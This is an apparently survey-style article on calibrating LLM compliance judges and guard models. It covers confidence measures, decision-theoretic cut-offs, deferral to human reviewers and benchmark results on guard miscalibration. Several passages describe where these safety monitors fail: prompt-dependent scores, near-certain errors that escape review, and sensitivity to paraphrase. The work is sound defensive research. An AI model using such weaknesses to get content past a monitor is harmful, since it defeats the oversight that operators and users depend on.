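# Calibration and abstention when language models judge whether a rule was broken

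## What a compliance judge reports and what it means for its confidence to be right

A compliance judge is a language model that takes a rule written in ordinary language and a piece of text or a record of conduct, and returns a verdict of violation or compliant. Companies use such judges to screen what chatbots write, what users post and what software agents do, often in volumes too large for people to check. Judges make mistakes, so the people who run them need to know how far to trust each verdict, and a judge can report a confidence score for that purpose. Researchers study whether this score matches the judge's real chance of being right (calibration) and when the judge should pass a case to a stronger judge or a person instead of giving a final verdict (abstention).

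Older moderation software was trained on thousands of labelled examples, without the policy behind the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a newer design, in which the model takes a policy and some content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. A developer can then change the rule by editing the policy. The same action can therefore violate one operator's policy and comply with another's, which is the starting point of *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

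Suppose a bank's customer assistant must not recommend a specific investment. A customer asks what to do with some savings, and the assistant writes, "many people your age choose an index fund such as X". The assistant is the generator, meaning the model or person whose output the judge assesses. Its reply names a fund and ties it to the customer's age, but it doesn't tell the customer to buy anything, and it may be a true statement about what other people do. A judge might return "violation, 70% confident", and the bank then has to decide how to act on that confidence.

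Researchers use decision theory to derive cut-offs from how harmful each kind of error is. Benchmark tests, controlled comparisons and statistical analyses measure how judges perform on cases with known labels. Annotation studies, records of real moderation and legal scholarship provide evidence about how people decide such cases and whether the labels were right.

### Four ways to get a number

The simplest way to get a judge's confidence is to ask for it. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, prompts judges for True or False followed by a confidence from 0 to 100. This verbalized confidence is available from any model that can write, but it changes with the phrasing of the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, also point out that it conflates whether the model's internal state carries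 a sign of uncertainty with whether the written number expresses that sign accurately.

Another way is to look at the moment when the model produces the verdict word. Before each word, a language model assigns a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the logits of the allowed verdict words alone and rescale them with the softmax function. For the bank's judge, with z standing for a logit:

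$$p(\text{violation}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{violation}}}}{e^{z_{\text{violation}}} + e^{z_{\text{compliant}}}}$$

The rescaling discards the probability that the model puts on words other than "violation" and "compliant". If the model puts 0.3 on "violation", 0.1 on "compliant" and 0.6 on other words, the formula gives 0.75, the same result as for a model that puts 0.75 on "violation" and 0.25 on "compliant". Some vendors also do not release these token probabilities. Hsiao reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

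The operator can also run the judge several times on the same case, with some randomness in its choice of words, and use the share of runs that reach a verdict as the confidence in that verdict. If seven of ten runs end in "violation", the confidence is 0.7. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, found that this method worked best with ten runs, which take about ten times as much computation as a single run. The share measures how consistent the judge is, so a judge that misreads a case the same way in every run will have a confidence of 1.0 in a wrong verdict.

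Radharapu and colleagues propose a probe, a small classifier that reads the judge's internal activations (the numbers the network computes while producing an answer). They record the activations at the last token of the judge's output, label each past verdict right or wrong, and fit a linear model that predicts the label. A probe adds almost no computation to a verdict, but it requires labelled cases and access to the model's activations, which rules it out for anyone who uses a judge through a provider's API.

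The four numbers can differ for the same case. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its written confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse, so a claim that "the judge is calibrated" means little unless it specifies which signal.

### Confidence in a verdict and probability of a violation

"Confidence" can mean two things. The violation probability, p, is the probability that the case breaks the rule. Confidence, c, is the probability that the verdict is right. c equals p when the verdict is "violation" and 1 − p when it is "compliant". A result of "compliant, 0.9" therefore means a 0.1 probability of violation, but an operator who sorts cases by the number alone will place it next to cases judged "violation" with 0.9 confidence.

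When the operator moves the cut-off away from 0.5, the verdict can be the answer to which the judge assigns the lower probability. For example, a bank that fears missed violations might flag every reply with a violation probability above 0.2. A reply at 0.3 then gets the verdict "violation", with a confidence of 0.3. By the judge's estimate, that verdict is probably wrong, but the bank accepts this because it has decided that misses are worse than false alarms.

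A judge's confidence in its verdicts can be calibrated even when its violation probabilities are not. Suppose a judge attaches 0.8 confidence to all its verdicts, half of them "violation" and half "compliant". If its compliant verdicts are always right and its violation verdicts are right 60% of the time, then 80% of all verdicts are right and the confidence is perfectly calibrated. Yet only 60% of the cases it gave a violation probability of 0.8 are violations, and this is the figure that matters to a bank that acts on flags.

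### Calibration and discrimination

The formal definition, as Liu and colleagues give it, is that for every value p between 0 and 1,

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$$

where ŷ is the judge's verdict, y the true label and p̂ the stated confidence. Among all verdicts stated at 0.8, in other words, 80% are right. This is a property of a whole collection of cases and tells nobody which of the verdicts are the wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the extreme case: a model that always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. It is also useless for deciding which cases a person should look at.

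What that model lacks is discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to true violations than to compliant cases. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a plain meaning. Pick one true violation and one compliant case at random; AUROC is the probability that the violation has the higher score s, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(s(\text{violation}) > s(\text{compliant})\big)$$

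Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense apply the same formula to confidence to calculate the probability that a right verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one. Both versions depend only on the order of the scores. A judge that assigns a violation probability of 0.99 to every violation and 0.90 to every compliant case therefore has an AUROC of 1, even though 0.90 is far too high for compliant cases.

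Milder versions of this turn up in real systems. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models, which are judges that screen a chatbot's traffic for unsafe content. Qwen3Guard ranked cases best. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a related ranking measure, averaged 94.06 out of 100, against 92.66 for the paper's own model. But its average calibration error was higher, at 0.138 against 0.0875. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it holds the model fixed, although it studies predictions of events instead of rule violations. A probe and the model's written confidence had almost the same AUROC, 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe's calibration error was 0.044 and the written confidence's was 0.093. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time.

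Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. An operator with enough labelled cases can fit a recalibration map, a function that converts each raw score into the frequency observed at that score. If the raw scores don't rank the cases in a useful order, no such function can fix that.

### One thousand verdicts

Calibration error needs a formula, and the standard one is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N verdicts into M groups, called bins, by stated confidence. For each bin B<sub>m</sub> it takes the gap between the share of right verdicts (acc) and the average confidence (conf), and it averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

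$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Say the bank's judge gives 1,000 verdicts. It gives 800 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 80% of those are right. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 0.6, and 55% of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13. A bank that trusted the 0.95 would expect 40 mistakes among those 800 verdicts and would get 160. Lek and colleagues separately track the share of all cases that a model gets wrong with a confidence above 90%, which is 16% here.

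ECE has known weaknesses. Its value depends on how one draws the bins, and within a wide bin overconfident and underconfident verdicts can cancel. It also rewards a judge for giving up. If the judge had attached 0.75, its overall accuracy, to all 1,000 verdicts, its ECE would have been zero. The Brier score closes that loophole by averaging the squared distance between each stated probability and what happened:

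$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Here y is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, and a lower score is better. The formula gives the same result if we use violation probabilities and set y to 1 for a true violation. The results for the 1,000 verdicts are below, with AUROC computed on confidence.

| Confidence attached to the 800 and the 200 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
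|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.60, as stated | 0.13 | 0.196 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 and 0.55, after recalibration | 0 | 0.178 | 0.61 |

The last two rows have the same ECE but different Brier scores. Recalibration leaves the AUROC at 0.61, which is low. The judge's main problem is that 160 of its 250 mistakes are in the same group as its best verdicts, so relabelling the groups cannot separate the two.

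### Recall at a fixed false alarm rate

AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, most of which don't matter to a bank. Each false alarm blocks a harmless reply to a customer. If the bank will accept blocking one in every hundred harmless replies, it needs to know the judge's recall (the share of true violations it flags) at the cut-off where the false alarm rate is 1%.

Two judges with the same AUROC can differ enormously at that point. Imagine one that scores half of all violations above every compliant case and scatters the other half evenly among the compliant cases. Its AUROC is 0.75, and at a 1% false alarm rate it catches just over half of the violations. Now imagine one that scores half of the compliant cases below every violation and cannot tell the remaining compliant cases from violations at all. Its AUROC is also 0.75, and at a 1% false alarm rate it catches 2%. (The second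 judge is still good for something: it can safely clear half of the harmless replies.)

Strict limits on false alarms matter most when the judge runs often. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes a guard that re-runs after each sentence of a streaming reply and stops the reply once the probability of harm passes a threshold. A harmless ten-sentence reply therefore has ten chances to set off a false alarm. Coarse scores can make a strict limit impossible to meet without turning the judge off in effect. If 5% of compliant cases share the judge's top score, a cut-off on that score can keep the false alarm rate to 1% only by flagging nothing.

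### Three reasons for doubt

The bank cannot tell from a confidence of 0.6 why the judge is unsure. Textbooks divide uncertainty into epistemic, which comes from a model's lack of knowledge and which more training or better retrieval can reduce, and aleatoric, which comes from ambiguity in the input and cannot be reduced. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, argues that uncertainty from an underspecified task does not strictly fit either class, and it treats missing input information as a separate source. For compliance judging, it is more useful to ask whether the judge may have misread the case, whether facts are missing, or whether the rule does not settle the matter, because each problem has a different remedy.

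A judge can make an ordinary error by misreading. It might overlook "such as X" and treat the assistant's sentence as general talk about index funds. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models on 1,000 conversations, with policies of about twenty rules each. The best model, GPT-5.5, found the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules stood alone, in 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others, and in 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts. Small error rates add up under exact-set scoring. If errors are independent, a judge that is right about each of twenty rules 97% of the time gets the whole set right only 54% of the time. The drop when exceptions are added is still a failure of reading, because the judge had all the information it needed. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports another symptom, which is that safety scores vary among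 paraphrases of the same reply. A stronger judge or a second look can help with errors like these.

A judge may also lack relevant facts. For example, the customer may have asked for the name of one typical fund, only as an illustration, in an earlier message that the judge never received. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that agreement between judges and human raters appeared to depend on what the raters knew beyond the text given to the judge. Raters of learners' essays, for example, may score each essay against the population of learners it comes from, but a judge given one essay has no access to that population. The paper's data could not separate this explanation from others, such as a shared tendency to avoid top marks. But when facts are missing, a better model will not supply them, so someone has to add them to the judge's input, in this case by retrieving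 the customer's earlier message.

The rule also leaves some cases open. The bank's word, "recommend", has long been hard to define in US securities law. The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), a compliance guide from the US securities regulator, states that whether a broker has made a recommendation "is not susceptible to a bright line definition". The answer depends on factors such as whether the message could reasonably be seen as a call to action, and a message is more likely to count the more closely it fits a particular customer or targeted group. By that test, "many people your age" makes the assistant's sentence more likely to be a recommendation but doesn't settle the question. Britain has since created a separate category for something close to the assistant's sentence. Under the rules in *PS25/22* (2025), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), firms with permission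 have been able since April 2026 to offer suggestions designed for groups of consumers with common characteristics. A bank rule that only distinguishes "recommends" from "does not recommend" has no separate label for such suggestions.

People also disagree on such cases. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners gave the same exam answer 1, 7 and 8 points. They agreed that its conclusions were correct but disagreed about how much a missing section number mattered, and the regulation did not settle which of them was right. The three language models in the study all gave nearly the same score, between the human extremes, so treating agreement among judges as confidence would have made this look like an easy case.

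*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that more reasoning does not remove this kind of doubt. In the study, judges compared pairs of answers on several criteria and were told to declare a pair undecided whenever the criteria conflicted. Six models without reasoning passed every control case but still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In a related test, three models with reasoning switched on broke the instruction in only 2 of 9,720 judgments, but they had been explicitly told to withhold a winner. When the rubric did not say how to weigh the criteria against each other, the reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol chose a winner in 29.8% of 400 conflicts without declaring the premise it had added. The study tested comparisons rather than findings of violation, but the bank's judge is in the same position when it has to weigh a named fund against the lack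 of any instruction to buy.

An unsettled rule also makes calibration harder to define, because the definition needs a true label y for every case. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) notes that an ambiguous item or criterion can have more than one correct rating. If three of five compliance officers call the assistant's sentence a violation, a test that keeps only the majority label will mark "violation" as right. A judge that gave "violation" a probability of 0.6 will then look underconfident, even though 0.6 matches the share of officers who chose that label. One response is to use soft labels, which keep the split. The bank can also write down whether naming a fund as an example counts as recommending it.

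## What decision theory says about cut-offs and sending cases to a person

How the bank should handle a reply depends on both the probability of a violation and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Decision theory combines the two by calculating an expected loss for each possible action, which is the sum of the loss from each outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss.

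### The cut-off without review

Suppose that the bank can only flag a reply, which blocks it, or let it through. If the violation probability is p, the reply is compliant with probability 1 − p, so flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a false alarm. Letting it through has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

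If the bank counts a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 9, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. As with the earlier cut-off of 0.2, the bank will flag some replies that are probably harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

Doubling both costs doesn't change the cut-off, so the bank needs only their ratio, not their values in pounds. But it must measure all costs from the same baseline. Elkan criticises a well-known loan dataset whose cost table assigns 1 to refusing a good borrower and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the lender's cash position after a refusal is the same in both cases. The bank could similarly overlook the cost of flagging a true violation. If every blocked reply leaves a customer waiting, at a cost of 1, then flagging costs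 1 whether or not the reply broke the rule. Letting the reply through still has an expected cost of 9p, so the cut-off rises to 1/9, or about 0.11.

### Review at a fixed price

Now suppose the bank can also send a reply to a compliance officer who is always right, at a fixed cost per review. Review is cheaper than letting the reply through if p times the cost of a miss exceeds the cost of review. It is cheaper than flagging if 1 − p times the cost of a false alarm does. Review is therefore the best choice when

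$$\frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{miss}}} < p < 1 - \frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

If a review costs 0.5, the band runs from 0.5/9 (about 0.056) to 0.5. The bank lets through replies below the band and flags those above it.

| Violation probability | Cost of letting through | Cost of flagging | Cost of review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.5 | let through |
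| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.5 | review |
| 0.30 | 2.70 | 0.70 | 0.5 | review |
| 0.70 | 6.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 | flag |

If the judge gives the index fund sentence a violation probability of 0.7, the bank should flag it without sending it to an officer. The flag has a 0.3 probability of being wrong, but a wrong flag costs so little that paying someone to check isn't worth it. The bank should send a reply with a probability of 0.1 to an officer, even though a judge with an ordinary cut-off of 0.5 would call it compliant with 0.9 confidence.

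The band exists only if its lower limit is below its upper limit, which requires that

$$C_{\text{review}} < \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}} \times C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

For the bank this is 0.9, the expected cost of either flagging a case or letting it through at the old cut-off of 0.1. The expected cost of deciding without a review is highest at that point, so a review that costs more than 0.9 isn't worthwhile for any case.

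C. K. Chow worked out the original rule for pattern recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule's usual modern form, in which both kinds of error have a loss of 1 and withholding a decision has a loss of c, which is less than 0.5. The system withholds a decision whenever p lies between c and 1 − c. The bank's band is the same rule with unequal losses for the two kinds of error.

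Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tried such rules on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. With a perfect reviewer, a day that the model calls safe should go to review if the chance of error is above 0.01, and a day that it calls warm only if the chance is above 0.33. Most of the savings in their test came from adjusting the cut-off to the costs, which doesn't require a reviewer. This reduced the cost per day from about 2.6, at a cut-off of 0.5, to 0.596. Chow's rule with a perfect simulated reviewer reduced it further, to 0.416.

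### When the stated probability is wrong

These limits are right only if p is the true frequency of violations. Suppose that only 80% of the replies the judge scores at 0.95 are violations. The bank flags these replies, and flagging them is still the right action at the true figure, but it will get 200 false alarms per 1,000 flags instead of the 50 it expected.

Now suppose that when the judge gives a 0.02 probability of a violation, the true rate is 0.1. The bank lets these replies through, although 0.1 is inside the review band. For every 1,000 of them, it expects 20 misses and gets 100. Those misses cost 900, while reviewing all 1,000 replies would have cost 500.

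The larger error, 0.15, changed no decision, while the smaller one, 0.08, led to the wrong decision for every reply in its group. Using a rejection cost of 0.2, Charoenphakdee and colleagues make the general point that once p is known to be above 0.8, it makes no difference whether it is above 0.88 or 0.96. ECE cannot show which gaps matter because that depends on the costs, and ECE weights gaps only by the number of cases. If a flag also ended the customer's chat, so that a false alarm cost 5, the review band would extend up to 0.9, and the replies that the judge wrongly put at 0.95 would need to go to an officer.

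Several authors have concluded that Chow's rule is unsuitable for estimated probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) also calls the rule inappropriate for scores estimated from data. All real scores are estimated, so the practical question is how much their inaccuracy worsens the trade-off.

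In the river study, Yu and colleagues compared Chow's rule with a second model trained to predict the first model's errors. When the first model was well calibrated, Chow's rule led to a loss of 0.416 a day, against 0.567 for the second model, even though the second model ranked errors slightly better (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869). The second model had to identify days with a 1% risk of error after training on only 1,195 days, and the first model was wrong on about 98 of those. When the researchers deliberately made the first model overconfident, the result reversed, with a loss of 1.478 a day for Chow's rule and 0.566 for the second model.

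When a classifier ranks cases well but gives probabilities that are too extreme, Elkan suggests finding the cut-off by experiment on labelled cases. If 5% of replies given a probability of 0.01 turn out to be violations, and 10% of those given 0.02, the bank should start reviewing just above 0.01. A cut-off found this way may not suit other data. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a cheap judge, JEV, that hands its less confident cases to OpenAI's much more expensive GPT-6. They measured how confident JEV had to be to keep a case for the pair to stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy. JEV could keep every case on one benchmark, but it needed a confidence of 0.8 on another and 0.99 on a third, which meant handing over 90% of the third benchmark's cases.

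### Reviewers who make mistakes

Compliance officers also make mistakes. If an officer is right with probability a, Yu and colleagues add the expected cost of the officer's own errors to the price of the review:

$$C_{\text{review}} + (1 - a)\big[\,p\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1 - p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}\big]$$

The bank's review band shrinks quickly as accuracy falls.

| Officer's accuracy | Review band |
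|---|---|
| 100% | 0.056 to 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.064 to 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.073 to 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.095 to 0.115 |
| below 78% | none |

The upper limit falls most because flagging a likely violation automatically avoids the risk that an officer wrongly lets it through, which carries a loss of 9.

Yu and colleagues show that review raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases handed over, so the officer's accuracy on the cases the bank sends is what matters. In their test, the model was already right on 93% of the days it handed over, because the heavy penalty for a miss made it hand over many days that it had probably judged correctly. Simulated reviewers with 90% accuracy therefore lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while reviewers with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. The simulated errors fell at random, but real officers probably make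 more mistakes on hard cases, so their accuracy on routine work will overstate how much they can help.

The same calculation applies when the reviewer is a stronger model instead of a person. The model costs less, but it may share the first judge's mistakes. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about which of two answers is correct, Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors and repeated the other 15, which would have remained wrong at any cut-off.

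### Too few review slots

If 300 replies fall inside the band and the officers have time for only 100, Yu and colleagues prove that the bank should send them the replies with the largest expected saving. This saving is the cost of the best automatic action minus the cost of review. With a perfect officer, reviewing a reply at 0.1 saves 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, reviewing one at 0.3 saves 0.2, and reviewing one at 0.5 saves nothing. Ranking by lowest confidence would reverse this order, because the judge is least confident at 0.5.

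A mistake can also do more harm in some cases than in others. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes moderation systems that rank posts for review by predicted views, predicted severity and the time a review takes.

A backlog adds losses from waiting. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) model a queue in which each case sent to an expert can delay later ones, and show that the best cut-off depends on the queue's length. If waiting added 0.3 to the loss from each review, the bank's band would narrow to between 0.089 and 0.2.

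Saketos and colleagues also describe a problem for systems that learn from their own reviews. The system gets feedback on the judge's accuracy only when an expert reviews a case. If it overestimates that accuracy at some level of confidence, it stops sending those cases to experts and never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. This applies to the bank's replies at 0.02. Their proposed algorithm uses a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come in. The bank could also ask its officers to read a random sample of the replies it let through.

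Other work sets limits for individual reviewers. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) caps the number of cases each expert gets per batch, such as a day's work, because a workload that balances over a month can still overwhelm people on a given day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a reviewer's performance change with the number of cases already handled. In the bank example, *a* would change during a shift, and the review band would change with it.

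### Learning which cases people judge better

Chow's rule charges the same price for every review, as if people were equally good at all cases. Learning to defer drops that assumption. The system studies past cases for which it has both the correct label and a person's answer, and it learns where people do better than the model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the approach to work by Madras and colleagues. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that, if all errors cost the same and review is free, the system should hand over a case x whenever

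$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \le P(\text{person is right} \mid x)$$

The left side is the probability that the model's best answer is right. A person may be more likely to be right because they have information the model lacks, such as the customer's earlier request for the name of one typical fund. The bank should therefore send replies that depend on earlier messages to a person, even at some confidence levels where it would otherwise accept the model's answer.

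Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the model's possible outputs and train the whole system together, so that the model can concentrate on cases that people get wrong. The main alternative is to estimate separately how likely the model and the person are to be right, then compare the two estimates. Joint training helped a great deal when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images, it classified 70.1% of pictures correctly, against 62.3% for separate estimates. On 24,783 tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, joint training scored 92.9% and separate estimates 92.4%, a difference small enough to be noise. Both tests used simulated experts.

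In the tweet experiment, the classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the two false alarm rates. A simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups had a gap of only 0.03. When the researchers combined the two by comparing separate estimates of their confidence, the gap roughly doubled from the classifier's level to 0.449.

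A bank that uses a language model through an API can't retrain it, but it can still learn which cases to send to a person. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, did this with eye scans of people with diabetes. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm about 4%. The researchers ranked scans by the expected difference between human and algorithmic error, left some to the algorithm and divided the doctors' time among the rest. This lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, partly because more doctors looked at each remaining scan.

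Learning-to-defer methods don't always do better than Chow's rule. In the river study, two such methods built on top of the fixed model had costs of 1.048 and 1.310 a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule.

### When officers disagree about the rule

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove a similar result for when reviewers can take only a limited number of cases. The best policy ranks cases by the model's expected loss minus the human's and sends those at the top to people. Disagreement among experts adds to the human loss, because a case they would split on goes to one of them, who may give either answer. A calculation based on the experts' average answer misses this.

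Suppose again that three in five compliance officers call the index fund sentence a violation. If the bank treats the majority view as correct, an officer picked at random will give the correct answer 60% of the time, well below the 78% at which review becomes worth its cost. Three officers voting would reach the majority view about 65% of the time, at three times the cost. Raghu and colleagues' model allows for such cases, in which extra human effort may reduce the error very little. Here the officers have read the sentence correctly and have all the facts, so another opinion only adds a vote on a question that the rule leaves open.

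The bank can settle that question with a written ruling. If the assistant writes 400 such sentences a month, reviewing them takes 200 units a month, even if the officers make no mistakes. A ruling that takes 50 units of staff time to agree on would save that much reviewing in about a week. Okati and colleagues don't consider changing the rule, but their result explains why review helps so little here. The bank still needs a way to recognise these cases. Past disagreement among officers on similar replies is a better sign than the violation probability, which doesn't show why the judge is unsure.

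### Where the costs come from

Even with true probabilities, the theory gives the right cut-off only if the people concerned agree on the costs. The bank's costs of 1, 9 and 0.5 are assumptions, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that such costs are usually unknown in practice. They also differ from one group to another. *How do you feel?* (2023), on hate speech detection, points out that an undecided case takes up a moderator's time, which matters to the platform, whereas users care more about their exposure to hateful content. A bank's customers and its compliance department might likewise disagree about how bad it is to block a helpful reply.

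In the formula for the review band, if the officer is reliable, the cost of a miss affects only the lower limit and the cost of a false alarm affects only the upper one. If the compliance department insists that a miss costs 20 instead of 9, review starts at 0.025 but still ends at 0.5. A dispute over the cost of a miss is therefore about how many apparently compliant replies the officers should read. Lawyers have long argued about a similar ratio, Blackstone's, which weighs the guilty who escape against the innocent who suffer.

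An operator who can't get agreement on how bad each kind of error is can set a maximum error rate instead, and there are statistical tests that guarantee one. Li and colleagues set a similar limit: they allowed their pair of judges to lose at most two points of accuracy against GPT-6, then looked for the cheapest cut-off. The operator no longer has to weigh the errors explicitly, but the cut-off still implies a weighting. If no cases go to a person, a bank that flags every reply with a violation probability above 0.1 is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

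## Benchmark tests of written confidence and token probabilities

The bank's cut-offs assume that the judge's probabilities are roughly right. Researchers check this by running judges on cases that already have labels.

### Guard models

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve public datasets of users' prompts and chatbots' responses. They took confidence from token probabilities and tested only the choice between safe and unsafe, because guards and datasets sort harms into different categories. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, for MD-Judge. WildGuard and two versions of Meta's Llama Guard gave most of their verdicts a confidence between 90% and 100%. Results varied widely between datasets (WildGuard's ECE on prompts ranged from 4.4% to 33.8%) and with the chatbot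 that wrote the responses.

Newer guards are not reliably better calibrated. Lek and colleagues compared thirteen guards on seven datasets and found an average ECE of 9.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 12.7% for its successor, Llama Guard 4. The older WildGuard, at 10.9%, did better than Qwen3Guard, which came out in 2025. Llama Guard 4 had by far the worst log loss, 1.69 against 0.47 for Llama Guard 3. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, so a wrong verdict has a log loss of 4.6 at a confidence of 0.99 and 9.2 at 0.9999. An average as high as 1.69 suggests that the guard made mistakes with near certainty, and a confidence cut-off will almost never send those to a compliance officer.

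The researchers' own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest ECE in that comparison. It hides some of the words in a reply and measures how well it can fill them in, once assuming the reply is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. It gets the violation probability from the difference rather than by predicting a verdict word, so many words contribute to the result. When the researchers revealed a prompt to ordinary guards a little at a time, the probability often jumped from low to nearly certain at a single phrase.

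A guard's number can also reflect the prompt when the guard is asked to judge only the reply. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one, and asked the guards to judge the reply. The unsafe prompt raised the share of replies called unsafe by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and by 31 for WildGuard. The share hardly changed for two guards that have separate instructions for prompts and replies. If the bank's judge has this weakness, a customer who asks "which fund should I buy?" could raise the violation probability of any reply, even one that declines to name a fund.

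Some of the measured error comes from differences in policy. Each dataset's labels follow the policy of whoever built it, and a guard trained on another policy will look confidently wrong wherever the two differ. Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team behind Qwen3Guard, added a third class, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. An operator can count this class as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode, where F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. On the Aegis dataset, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Lek and colleagues ran the model only in strict mode and measured an ECE of 26.9% on the OpenAI dataset. Part of that error probably comes from a mismatch between strict mode and the dataset's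 policy, and that part is little evidence of how the guard would do under a policy it was built for.

The Qwen team built the "controversial" class from disagreement between models, not between people. They split the training data in half and trained a strict and a lenient model on each half by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team classed content as "controversial" when the two models disagreed. The bank's index fund sentence might well land in a class like this. That would show that it lies close to a boundary, but not whether compliance officers would disagree about it.

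Choosing the judge with the lowest average calibration error can also be a mistake. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Among the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 12.7%, but it missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest, 36.8%, because it flagged 85% of the benign items. Its ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones. With the bank's costs of 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss, Llama's verdicts on these items would cost 0.77 per case and OLMo's 2.48. OLMo's would cost less if fewer than about 15% of cases were violations. Hu also tested four dedicated guards. They raised fewer false alarms than the general models and were better calibrated, but several missed more harmful content of kinds outside their documented coverage.

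### Judging against a written principle

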